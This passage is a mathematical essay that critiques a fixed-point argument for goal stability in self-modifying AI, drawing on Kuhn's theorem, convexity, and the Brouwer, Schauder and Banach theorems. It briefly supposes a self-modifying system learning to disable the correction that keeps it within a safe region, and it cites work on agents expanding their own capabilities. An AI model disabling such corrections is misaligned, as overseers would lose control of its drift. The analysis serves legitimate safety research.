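A system that randomises at every step can still reproduce the single choice if it changes the weights as it goes. After the first turn to the left, the left driver must be the one at the wheel, so its weight should rise from ½ to 1. In general, let P_A(h) and P_B(h) be the probabilities that A and B would produce the history h so far. The updated weight on A is

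w(h) = λP_A(h) / [λP_A(h) + (1−λ)P_B(h)],

which is Bayes' rule for the question of which system the coin picked. The next token x then has probability

w(h)·P_A(x | h) + (1−w(h))·P_B(x | h) = [λP_A(hx) + (1−λ)P_B(hx)] / [λP_A(h) + (1−λ)P_B(h)].

When we multiply these fractions along a whole text, each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving λP_A(text) + (1−λ)P_B(text). This is the probability of the text when we choose between the two systems once, at the start. For a system that acts in an environment, h also includes what the system observes. The environment's probabilities cancel from w(h), so only the probabilities of the actions matter.

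Suppose model A uses British spelling for 90% of the words where spelling differs, and model B for 10%. If the mixture starts with equal weights and updates them after each word, three British spellings in a row raise A's weight to 0.729/0.730, or 99.9%, and the chance that the next one is British to about 90%. If the weights stay equal, that chance stays at 50%.

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, note that most language model ensembles combine next-token probabilities without this correction, and so sample from a biased version of the mixture over whole texts. One of their experiments, which multiplied probabilities instead of averaging them, shows how much this can matter. It combined GPT-2's continuations of "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". Multiplying token by token gave too much probability to vague endings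 such as "a great guy", and too little to "Carl Sagan". The scores for whole texts correlated at 0.958 with those from a prompt asking for a physicist and author, while the token-by-token scores correlated at 0.090.

The general result is Kuhn's theorem, which game theorists have known since 1953. A mixed strategy picks a complete plan at random before play begins, while a behavioural strategy randomises separately at each decision. As given in the textbook *Game Theory* (2015), the theorem is that every mixed strategy has a behavioural strategy with the same probabilities for all final outcomes, provided that the player has perfect recall, meaning they never forget earlier moves or information.

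The equivalence fails without memory. Suppose a driver randomises at each of two turns but forgets the first before reaching the second. The driver goes left with probability p at the first turn and q at the second, and q cannot depend on what happened at the first. The chance of left then right is p(1−q). For this to be zero, either p = 0, which rules out left-left, or q = 1, which rules out right-right. So the driver cannot go left-left half the time and right-right the other half. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (2021) proves that perfect recall is, in general, necessary for step-by-step randomising to be as powerful as one random choice at the start.

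The behaviour mixture also needs memory, but only enough to store the result of the coin toss. Updating the weights requires a running record of how well each system fits the history, and in general both systems must run to produce that record.

| Mixture of the two drivers | Systems run at each step | Chance of passing the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged steering angle | 2 | 0 |
| Fresh coin at each step | 1 | 2/1024 |
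| One coin at the start | 1 | 1 |
| Step-by-step coin with updated weights | 2 | 1 |

### How often each state and action occurs

Some purposes require only the right frequencies, and then a policy without memory can be enough. The standard setting is a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Let μ(s, a) be the share of time a policy spends in state s taking action a, with later steps discounted by a factor γ below 1:

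μ(s, a) = (1−γ)·Σ_t γᵗ·P(s_t = s, a_t = a).

A table of non-negative numbers is the frequency table of some policy exactly when, for every state s′,

Σ_a μ(s′, a) = (1−γ)·p₀(s′) + γ·Σ_(s,a) P(s′ | s, a)·μ(s, a),

where p₀ gives the starting probabilities. The equation balances the time spent in s′ against the ways of getting there. Both conditions are linear in μ, so any weighted average of two valid tables is valid. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the resulting set as a convex polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon. It also gives the rule for recovering a policy from a table: in state s, take action a with probability μ(s, a)/Σ_a′ μ(s, a′).

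The recovered policy has no memory, but according to *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018), any policy, even one that depends on the whole history, has the same discounted frequencies as some memoryless randomised policy. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) similarly describes the set of achievable undiscounted long-run frequencies as the mixtures of those that deterministic memoryless policies achieve.

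The recovered policy differs from a plain average of the two policies because its action probabilities in each state also depend on how much time each policy spends there. Suppose A spends 80% of its time in state s and always turns left there, while B spends 20% of its time in s and always turns right. In an equal mixture, left turns in s take up 40% of the time and right turns 10%, so the recovered policy turns left in s with probability 80%. A plain average would give 50%.

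Whether this policy gets past the obstacle depends on what counts as a state. If the state includes the car's position, only the left driver ever reaches the positions on the left, so the recovered policy keeps steering left there and always succeeds. If every step looks the same, the recovered policy flips a fresh coin at each step. It turns left half the time, as the behaviour mixture does, but crashes in 99.8% of its runs. Two policies can therefore have the same frequencies and still produce different runs. This matters for Goertzel's dynamic states, which also record only how likely each state is during an interval.

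### Requirements that survive mixing

Validity often means meeting a requirement on what a system probably does. Suppose a system is valid if the probability H of causing harm during a run is at most ε. For a behaviour mixture of A and B,

H(mixture) = λ·H(A) + (1−λ)·H(B) ≤ λε + (1−λ)ε = ε,

so the cap survives. Chan and colleagues use the same algebra for correct answers. The expected accuracy of a mixture over whole texts is the weighted average of its members' accuracies, so it cannot beat the better member. The mixture is safe in this sense for the same reason that it is unexciting.

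The cap applies only to mixtures of whole runs. Neither driver ever crashes alone, but switching between them by fresh coin flips nearly always causes a crash, and averaging their steering angles always does.

A cap on variance fails even for a single choice. Let one system always output 0 and the other always output 10. Each has variance 0, but their equal mixture has mean 5 and is always 5 away from it, so its variance is 25. The general formula is

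Var(mixture) = λ·Var(A) + (1−λ)·Var(B) + λ(1−λ)·(m_A − m_B)²,

where m_A and m_B are the two means. The last term is never negative, so mixing can break an upper limit on variance but never a lower one. It is also the amount that output averaging saves in squared error. An output average of these two systems would always output 5, with variance 0, though it would never give either parent's answer.

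More generally, mixing preserves a requirement of the form "g is at most c" whenever g is a convex function of the probability distribution. Probabilities and expected values are linear in the distribution, so mixing preserves both upper and lower limits on them.

| Requirement on each system | Does every behaviour mixture meet it? |
|---|---|
| Probability of harm at most ε | Yes |
| Expected score at least c | Yes |
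| Probability of harm, given a dangerous request, at most ε | Yes, since it says P(harm and request) ≤ ε·P(request) |
| Variance at least v | Yes |
| Variance at most v | No |
| Same output after every restart | No |

The pattern in the last row, which also appeared in the one-neuron example, applies to goals too. Mixing would preserve a rule that goals must come from an approved list, but not a rule that the goal must be the same in every run.

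A mixture of two systems may not itself be one of the systems under discussion. The set of all probability distributions over systems is convex by definition, but a single admissible system can produce only some distributions over behaviour. For the forgetful driver with two turns, the probabilities always satisfy P(left-left)·P(right-right) = P(left-right)·P(right-left), since both sides equal pq(1−p)(1−q). Always-left and always-right both satisfy this equation. In their equal mixture, the left side is ¼ and the right side is 0, so no single forgetful driver can produce that mixture.

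An admissible system may lack other things besides memory. A deterministic system cannot toss a coin to choose between two networks, and a system with room for one network cannot store both, even if it runs only one at a time. Datres and colleagues analyse a subtler obstacle for networks that turn random noise into actions. If such a network is continuous and sometimes goes left and sometimes right, some noise values must produce actions in between. Suppose the noise u is a standard normal variable and the steering is 100u, cut off at −1 for full left and +1 for full right. The steering then falls strictly between the two about 0.8% of the time. Making the network steeper shrinks that share but never removes it, whereas using a separate coin to select one of two networks avoids it altogether. A designer can therefore build the behaviour mixture if allowed to add a coin, storage for both parents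 and a memory of the toss, but a class of systems defined without these need not contain it.

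## What a fixed-point argument about self-modifying AI needs from convexity

A fixed-point argument treats self-modification as a map F that sends each version of a system to the version it becomes after one round of changes. A fixed point is a version x with F(x) = x. If F acts on distributions over versions, a fixed point is a distribution that another round leaves unchanged. Goertzel relies on three classical theorems, which have different conditions on the set of versions and on F.

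| Theorem | The set | The map F from the set to itself | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brouwer | Nonempty, convex and compact, in finitely many dimensions | Continuous | At least one fixed point |
| Schauder | Nonempty, convex and compact, in any normed vector space | Continuous | At least one fixed point |
| Banach | Nonempty and complete, with a measure of distance d | A contraction | Exactly one fixed point, and repeating F leads to it from any start |

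A set is complete if every sequence whose members eventually get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the set. F is a contraction if there is a number c below 1 such that d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c·d(x, y) for all x and y.

Brouwer's theorem is easy to prove in one dimension. If F maps the interval from 0 to 1 continuously into itself, then F(x) − x is at least 0 at x = 0 and at most 0 at x = 1, so it equals 0 somewhere in the interval. The conclusion can fail if the set isn't compact. The map x + 1 has no fixed point on the real line, which is unbounded. The map (x + 1)/2 has none on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, because its only fixed point is 1, which that set leaves out. The conclusion can also fail if the map isn't continuous. For example, a map on the interval from 0 to 1 that sends every number below ½ to 1 and all the others to 0 has no fixed point.

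### From metagoal to fixed point

Goertzel's map F takes the dynamic state R(t), which covers the M minutes starting at time t, to the next state, R(t + M). His argument has six steps.

1. The metagoal directs the system to keep its future dynamic states, with high probability, within a compact set. Goertzel suggests that limits on hardware, such as a cap on processors and energy, would ensure this.
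2. The metagoal also directs the system to keep them within a convex set.
3. It directs the system to make each dynamic state depend continuously on earlier ones.
4. By Schauder's theorem, there is then a distribution R* with F(R*) = R*.
5. Constructive versions of the theorem provide a search that finds, for any ε above 0, a point x that F moves by less than ε. The search divides the set into cells, tests points in them and subdivides the promising cells.
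6. The system searches among its possible self-modifications and rejects those that lead to large drifts. This resembles the search in step 5, so R(t) should end up close to an approximate fixed point.

Goertzel calls this an argument sketch and "not a strict proof". One gap is that the metagoal's conditions hold only with high probability, while Schauder's theorem requires that F never take a system out of the set. A system with a 1% chance of leaving for good in each interval has a 37% chance of still being inside after 100 intervals. Goertzel expects that a version of the theorem would still hold with such exceptions, but he doesn't state one.

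Step 6 has a more serious problem. F describes everything the system does, including its search, so the search can't try out points independently of F. The search leads towards a fixed point only if the system prefers modifications that keep R(t + M) close to R(t). Goertzel's sketch includes this preference, but the metagoal itself only limits how far the goals may move in N minutes, where N is much shorter than M.

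Suppose a system's goals are a point on the rim of a disc of radius 1, and the point rotates by 5° around the centre every N minutes. Each move covers a distance of about 0.087, which is within the limit of k = 0.1. The disc is compact, the set of all distributions over it is compact and convex, and the rotation is continuous. But if M = 18N, each interval covers a quarter of the circle, so the dynamic state cycles through the four quarters and never approaches a fixed point.

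If M = 72N, each interval covers the whole circle and R(t + M) = R(t). The system is then exactly at a fixed point, although its goals reach the opposite side of the disc every 36 moves. Goertzel accepts that goals keep changing at a fixed point and expects the changes to stay within a bounded range, which they do here only because the disc is bounded.

### Rings and swaps

Rotating a ring by 90° about its centre leaves no point of the ring fixed, because the only fixed point is the centre, which lies in the hole. The ring is compact and the rotation is continuous, so convexity is the only one of Brouwer's conditions that fails.

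If version A rewrites itself into B and B rewrites itself into A, the rewriting map has no fixed point, even though the set {A, B} is compact and every map on two isolated points is continuous. We can make the set convex by adding the line segment between A and B. If the swap extends to the segment by sending λA + (1−λ)B to (1−λ)A + λB, the midpoint is a fixed point.

A self-modification that flips the sign of both weights swaps the one-neuron networks A = (1, 1) and B = (−1, −1). It leaves their weight average, (0, 0), unchanged. This network outputs 0 for every input and has twice the loss of either A or B on the task of returning the input. Adding mixtures to the space of models therefore produces a fixed point, but the network at that point doesn't do the task at all.

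Petersen and colleagues ask whether training can ever reach a fixed point for a network that learns to solve a differential equation. Schauder's theorem cannot settle this, because bounding the weights makes the set of functions the network can compute compact but not convex.

Working with parameters instead of functions avoids this difficulty in some cases. The parameter lists whose entries all lie between −C and C form a box, which is convex and compact. By Brouwer's theorem, any continuous update that keeps the parameters in the box leaves at least one parameter list unchanged, so the function computed with that list is unchanged too. But being in the box guarantees only that a network runs. For example, an update that flips the sign of every parameter maps the box to itself, and its only fixed point is the network whose parameters are all zero.

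An update defined on functions may also have no continuous counterpart on parameters. Petersen and colleagues prove that two networks can compute nearly the same function even when all the weights that produce one function are far from all the weights that produce the other. A small change in what a system does can therefore require a large jump in its weights.

### What convexity leaves open

Brouwer's and Schauder's theorems establish only that a fixed point exists, and a self-modifying system may never reach it. For example, rotating a disc by 90° satisfies Brouwer's conditions and leaves the centre fixed. If the rotation is repeated, every other point cycles through four positions and never gets closer to the centre. A self-modifying system could circle a fixed point forever in the same way.

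The fixed point can also be highly sensitive to the details of self-modification. Szymik (2012), in *Homotopies and the universal fixed point property*, gives an example on the interval from 0 to 3. The map equals 1 up to x = t, rises with slope 1 to reach 2 at x = t + 1, and then stays at 2. For t = 0.99, the only fixed point is 2. For t = 1.01, the only fixed point is 1, although the two maps never differ by more than 0.02. Szymik proves that for any convex set with more than one point in a Banach space (a complete normed vector space), no rule can select a fixed point for every continuous map so that the selected point varies continuously with the map. If the two ends of the interval stood for different goals, a tiny error in describing how a system modifies itself could move its predicted resting point from nearer one goal to nearer the other.

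Goertzel's search guarantees only approximate fixed points, which can be far from any true one. For example, the map F(x) = 0.999x + 0.001 moves the point 0 by only 0.001, but its only fixed point is 1. After 1,000 rounds, a system that started at 0 has moved 63% of the way to 1. Someone who checked only whether each round made a small change would wrongly conclude that the system was stable.

Finding even an approximate fixed point can take a lot of computation. A grid with ten test points along each dimension has a million points in six dimensions and ten billion in ten. Goertzel concedes that the general search is "fairly computationally intractable" and proposes training a model of F to guide the search towards promising cells. How much this would help depends on how regular F is.

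### Distributions over versions

The convexity condition looks much easier to meet if we take it literally, as a statement about distributions. Suppose that self-modification is a Markov process, meaning that the current version, including its memory and goals, determines the probabilities of the next one. If P(y | x) is the probability that version x becomes version y, one round turns the distribution μ into

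(Fμ)(y) = Σ_x μ(x)·P(y | x).

This map is linear, so F(λμ + (1−λ)ν) = λFμ + (1−λ)Fν. The set of all distributions over versions is convex whatever the versions are. If the set of versions is compact and the probabilities of the next version change continuously with the current one, the Krylov–Bogolyubov theorem (1937) guarantees an invariant distribution, which is a fixed point of F.

To prove it, start from any distribution μ and average the distributions of the first n rounds:

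μ_n = (1/n)·(μ + Fμ + F²μ + … + Fⁿ⁻¹μ).

Applying F shifts every term in the average μ_n one place along, so all but two terms cancel in the difference, leaving Fμ_n − μ_n = (Fⁿμ − μ)/n. Applying F once more to μ_n thus changes the probability of any event by at most 1/n. By compactness, a subsequence of these averages converges to a limit as n grows, and by continuity, F leaves that limit unchanged.

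The proof averages probability distributions over versions, not the versions themselves, so the versions can form a ring or be programs that have no meaningful average. If self-modification rotates the ring, the uniform distribution is invariant. If two versions, A and B, rewrite themselves into each other, the invariant distribution gives each a probability of one half.

An invariant distribution over systems is a much weaker result than a system that leaves itself unchanged. Suppose A rewrites itself as B, and B rewrites itself as A. If the system starts as A, its distribution alternates between all A and all B and never approaches half and half. If a fair coin picks the starting version, the distribution is half and half in every round, but the system still rewrites itself every time. The invariant distribution here describes our uncertainty about which version is running, or the share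 of time the system spends as each version.

An invariant distribution may also preserve none of the system's original properties. Suppose a third version, C, has different goals and never modifies itself again, and that A and B each have a 1% chance per round of becoming C. The only invariant distribution then puts all the probability on C. To exclude this outcome, one must assume that every version in the set has the right goals and that self-modification never leads out of the set. Every version in the invariant distribution then has those goals too, whether or not the set is convex.

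The argument still needs continuity. Goertzel argues that a system's decisions may jump while the probabilities of its behaviour change smoothly. This is possible only if there is some randomness near the point where the decision changes. Suppose versions are numbers from 0 to 1, and a version below ½ always becomes 1 while any other always becomes 0. Version 0.499 then becomes 1 and version 0.501 becomes 0, and describing these outcomes as probability distributions doesn't remove the jump. If instead the chance of becoming 1 falls gradually from 100% at version 0.4 to zero at version 0.6, the probabilities are continuous.

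### The neighbourhood of one ancestor

Goertzel needs only one compact, convex region that self-modification always maps into itself. The set of all possible AI versions doesn't have to be convex. The best candidate is the low-loss region around the descendants of one well-trained network, at least if "valid" means the network performs well. The mixtures that Schauder's theorem requires would then be working networks, and so would the fixed point.

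Convexity also helps a designer keep the system inside the region. After each self-modification, the designer can move any version that has left the region to the nearest point in it. In ordinary parameter space, a closed convex set has exactly one point nearest to any starting point, and that nearest point varies continuously with the starting point. Petersen and colleagues note that this projection may not be well defined for a non-convex set.

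The combined process then has a fixed point, but possibly only because of the correction. Suppose the region is the interval from 0 to 1 and each self-modification adds 0.1. With the correction, the system comes to rest at 1, where each self-modification still pushes it out of the region and the correction brings it back. If the system learned to disable the correction, it would start moving again.

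Changing the architecture takes the system out of the region around the original network, since a network with an extra layer has a different parameter space. New tools or code can also add versions outside it. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), a paper on coding agents that improve themselves, distinguishes self-modification within a fixed class of reachable systems from self-modification that expands the class. It argues that improvement escapes diminishing returns only if the class keeps expanding by enough. It also warns that frozen weights do not prove the class is fixed, because an agent may write and run new diagnostic tools during a task.

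If that is right, the best case for convexity applies mainly to systems whose improvement will level off. A system can improve while staying in its ancestor's neighbourhood, but it would probably have to leave to achieve the open-ended self-improvement that Goertzel has in mind.

### Contraction

Banach's theorem doesn't require convexity or compactness, and it gives more than the existence of a fixed point. If F is a contraction with factor c, each round reduces the distance to the fixed point to at most c times what it was. The fixed point is also stable. Szymik shows that if two contractions with factor c never differ by more than δ, their fixed points are at most δ/(1−c) apart. With c = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, the fixed points are at most 0.1 apart, whereas the fixed point in the earlier example jumped from 2 to 1.

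Contraction can also keep a system near its ancestor. Suppose that a ball of radius r around the ancestor contains only working networks, and that F is a contraction with factor c on this ball. If the ancestor's own first modification moves it by at most (1−c)·r, then F sends any x in the ball to a point whose distance from the ancestor is at most

c·r + (1−c)·r = r.

The system therefore stays in the ball and converges to a working network. With r = 1 and c = 0.9, the first modification may move the ancestor by up to 0.1.

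The swap between A and B becomes a contraction on distributions if each version has a small chance of staying as it is. Suppose each version rewrites itself into the other with probability 90% and otherwise stays the same. If p is the probability that the system is A, the next value is 0.9 − 0.8p, so each round multiplies the distance from ½ by 0.8. A system that started as A has a 55% chance of being A after ten rounds. The distribution converges to an even split, but an individual system still changes version in nine rounds out of ten on average.

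Goertzel bases another group of metagoals on contraction. The simplest requires each change in the goals G to be smaller than the previous one by a factor c:

d(G(t + N), G(t)) < c·d(G(t), G(t − N)).

He infers that F brings any two systems closer together on average and therefore has a unique stable distribution. This doesn't follow, because the metagoal compares a system's goals with its own earlier goals, not with another system's. Suppose one system's goals are at 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, and another's are at 10, 11, 11.5, 11.75 and so on. Both satisfy the metagoal with c = 0.6, but they stay 10 apart.

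The metagoal does make each system's goals converge, though where they end up depends on where they started. If the first change has size s, the next changes are smaller than cs, c²s and so on, so the total movement is at most s/(1−c). With c = 0.9, the goals move in total at most ten times as far as they did in the first step.

That limit assumes no outside disturbances. Goertzel compares the metagoal to a restoring force that balances random pushes and leaves only small fluctuations. However, the condition slows changes in the goals without pulling them back to any particular place, so random pushes can accumulate. After 100 independent pushes of one unit each in random directions, the goals would typically be about 10 units from where they began. A metagoal that measured distance from the original goals would provide the restoring force, but it would also prevent much of the evolution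 that Goertzel wants to allow. His list of ways the argument could fail includes strong noise, rare extreme events, multiple stable states, and gradual erosion of the metagoal's influence.

### A program that contains its own description

Self-reference provides another kind of fixed point that needs no convexity. In *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), an evaluation step V examines a program and a modification step M produces a changed version of it. If both steps are computable and always finish, Kleene's recursion theorem yields a program that can apply them to its own source code. The theorem requires no distances or averages, so it works for code as well as numbers.

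The program's relation to its own description is fixed here, but its output is a modified version of itself that may be quite different from the original. Kleene's theorem therefore shows that a self-improving program can exist, but not that repeated self-improvement ever settles down, which is what Goertzel needs.

### Shapes that can replace a convex set

Brouwer's theorem also holds for any set that one can bend continuously into a compact convex set and back again. The one-neuron network's perfect settings for relu(x), which lie on the hyperbola w₁·w₂ = 1, do not form a convex set, but the part of the curve with w₁ between 1/9 and 9 straightens into an interval. Every continuous self-modification that keeps networks on that part therefore has a perfect network as a fixed point. The theorem does not cover the whole branch of the hyperbola, which is not compact. Doubling w₁ while halving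 w₂ moves every network along the branch, so it has no fixed point there.

The theorem also extends to retracts. A subset X of Y is a retract of Y if some continuous map r sends all of Y into X and leaves every point of X where it is. If every continuous map from Y to itself has a fixed point, then so does every continuous map f from X to itself. Applying r and then f gives a continuous map from Y into X, so some y in Y satisfies f(r(y)) = y. This y lies in X because every value of f does, so r(y) = y and therefore f(y) = y.

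For example, the one-neuron network's outputs (a, b) at x = 2 and x = −2 always include at least one zero. On the task of returning the input, the pairs with loss at most 4 are those with b = 0 and a from 0 to 4, or a = 0 and b from −4 to 0. They form an L, which is not convex. But the L is a retract of the square with 0 ≤ a ≤ 4 and −4 ≤ b ≤ 0, under the map that sends (a, b) to (a + b, 0) if a + b ≥ 0 and to (0, a + b) otherwise. So every continuous self-modification of these output pairs has a fixed point.

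Lowering the loss limit to 3 removes the corner of the L and leaves two separate segments. A self-modification that swaps the two segments has no fixed point. On the full L, the fixed point of the same swap is the corner, which is again the network that outputs 0 for every input.

A compact absolute retract is a compact set that is a retract of every metric space containing it. Such a set need not be convex, but every continuous map from it to itself has a fixed point. The Lefschetz fixed-point theorem, as stated in *The fixed point property in every weak homotopy type* (Barmak, 2013), extends this result to compact absolute neighbourhood retracts with trivial rational homology. An absolute neighbourhood retract need only be a retract of some neighbourhood of itself in any metric space containing it. Trivial rational homology means, roughly, that the set has no holes that rational homology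 can detect.

The fixed-point result can fail if the space has holes. *A note on a fixed point theorem on topological cylinders* (2015) uses the sphere to show that a result for absolute retracts can fail for absolute neighbourhood retracts. A ring is a counterexample for the same reason. Rescaling a network's weight vector to length 1 after every update keeps the vector on a sphere, where the map that flips the sign of every weight has no fixed point.

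A compact set can be contractible, meaning that one can shrink it continuously to a point within itself, and still have a continuous map to itself with no fixed point. Szymik cites an example that Kinoshita published in 1953. For sets built from finitely many points, segments, triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts, contractibility does guarantee a fixed point, by a theorem of Lefschetz given in *Lecture Notes on Evasiveness of Graph Properties*.

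Sonthalia and colleagues specially trained a network to serve as a centre for other networks. The straight lines from such a centre to 50 suitably aligned networks form a set that can be shrunk continuously to the centre, so every continuous map from this set to itself has a fixed point. If the loss is low along all these lines, the fixed point is a good network, even where the lines between pairs of the 50 networks cross high barriers. But the self-modification would have to keep the system exactly on the 50 lines from the centre, in a parameter space with millions of dimensions.
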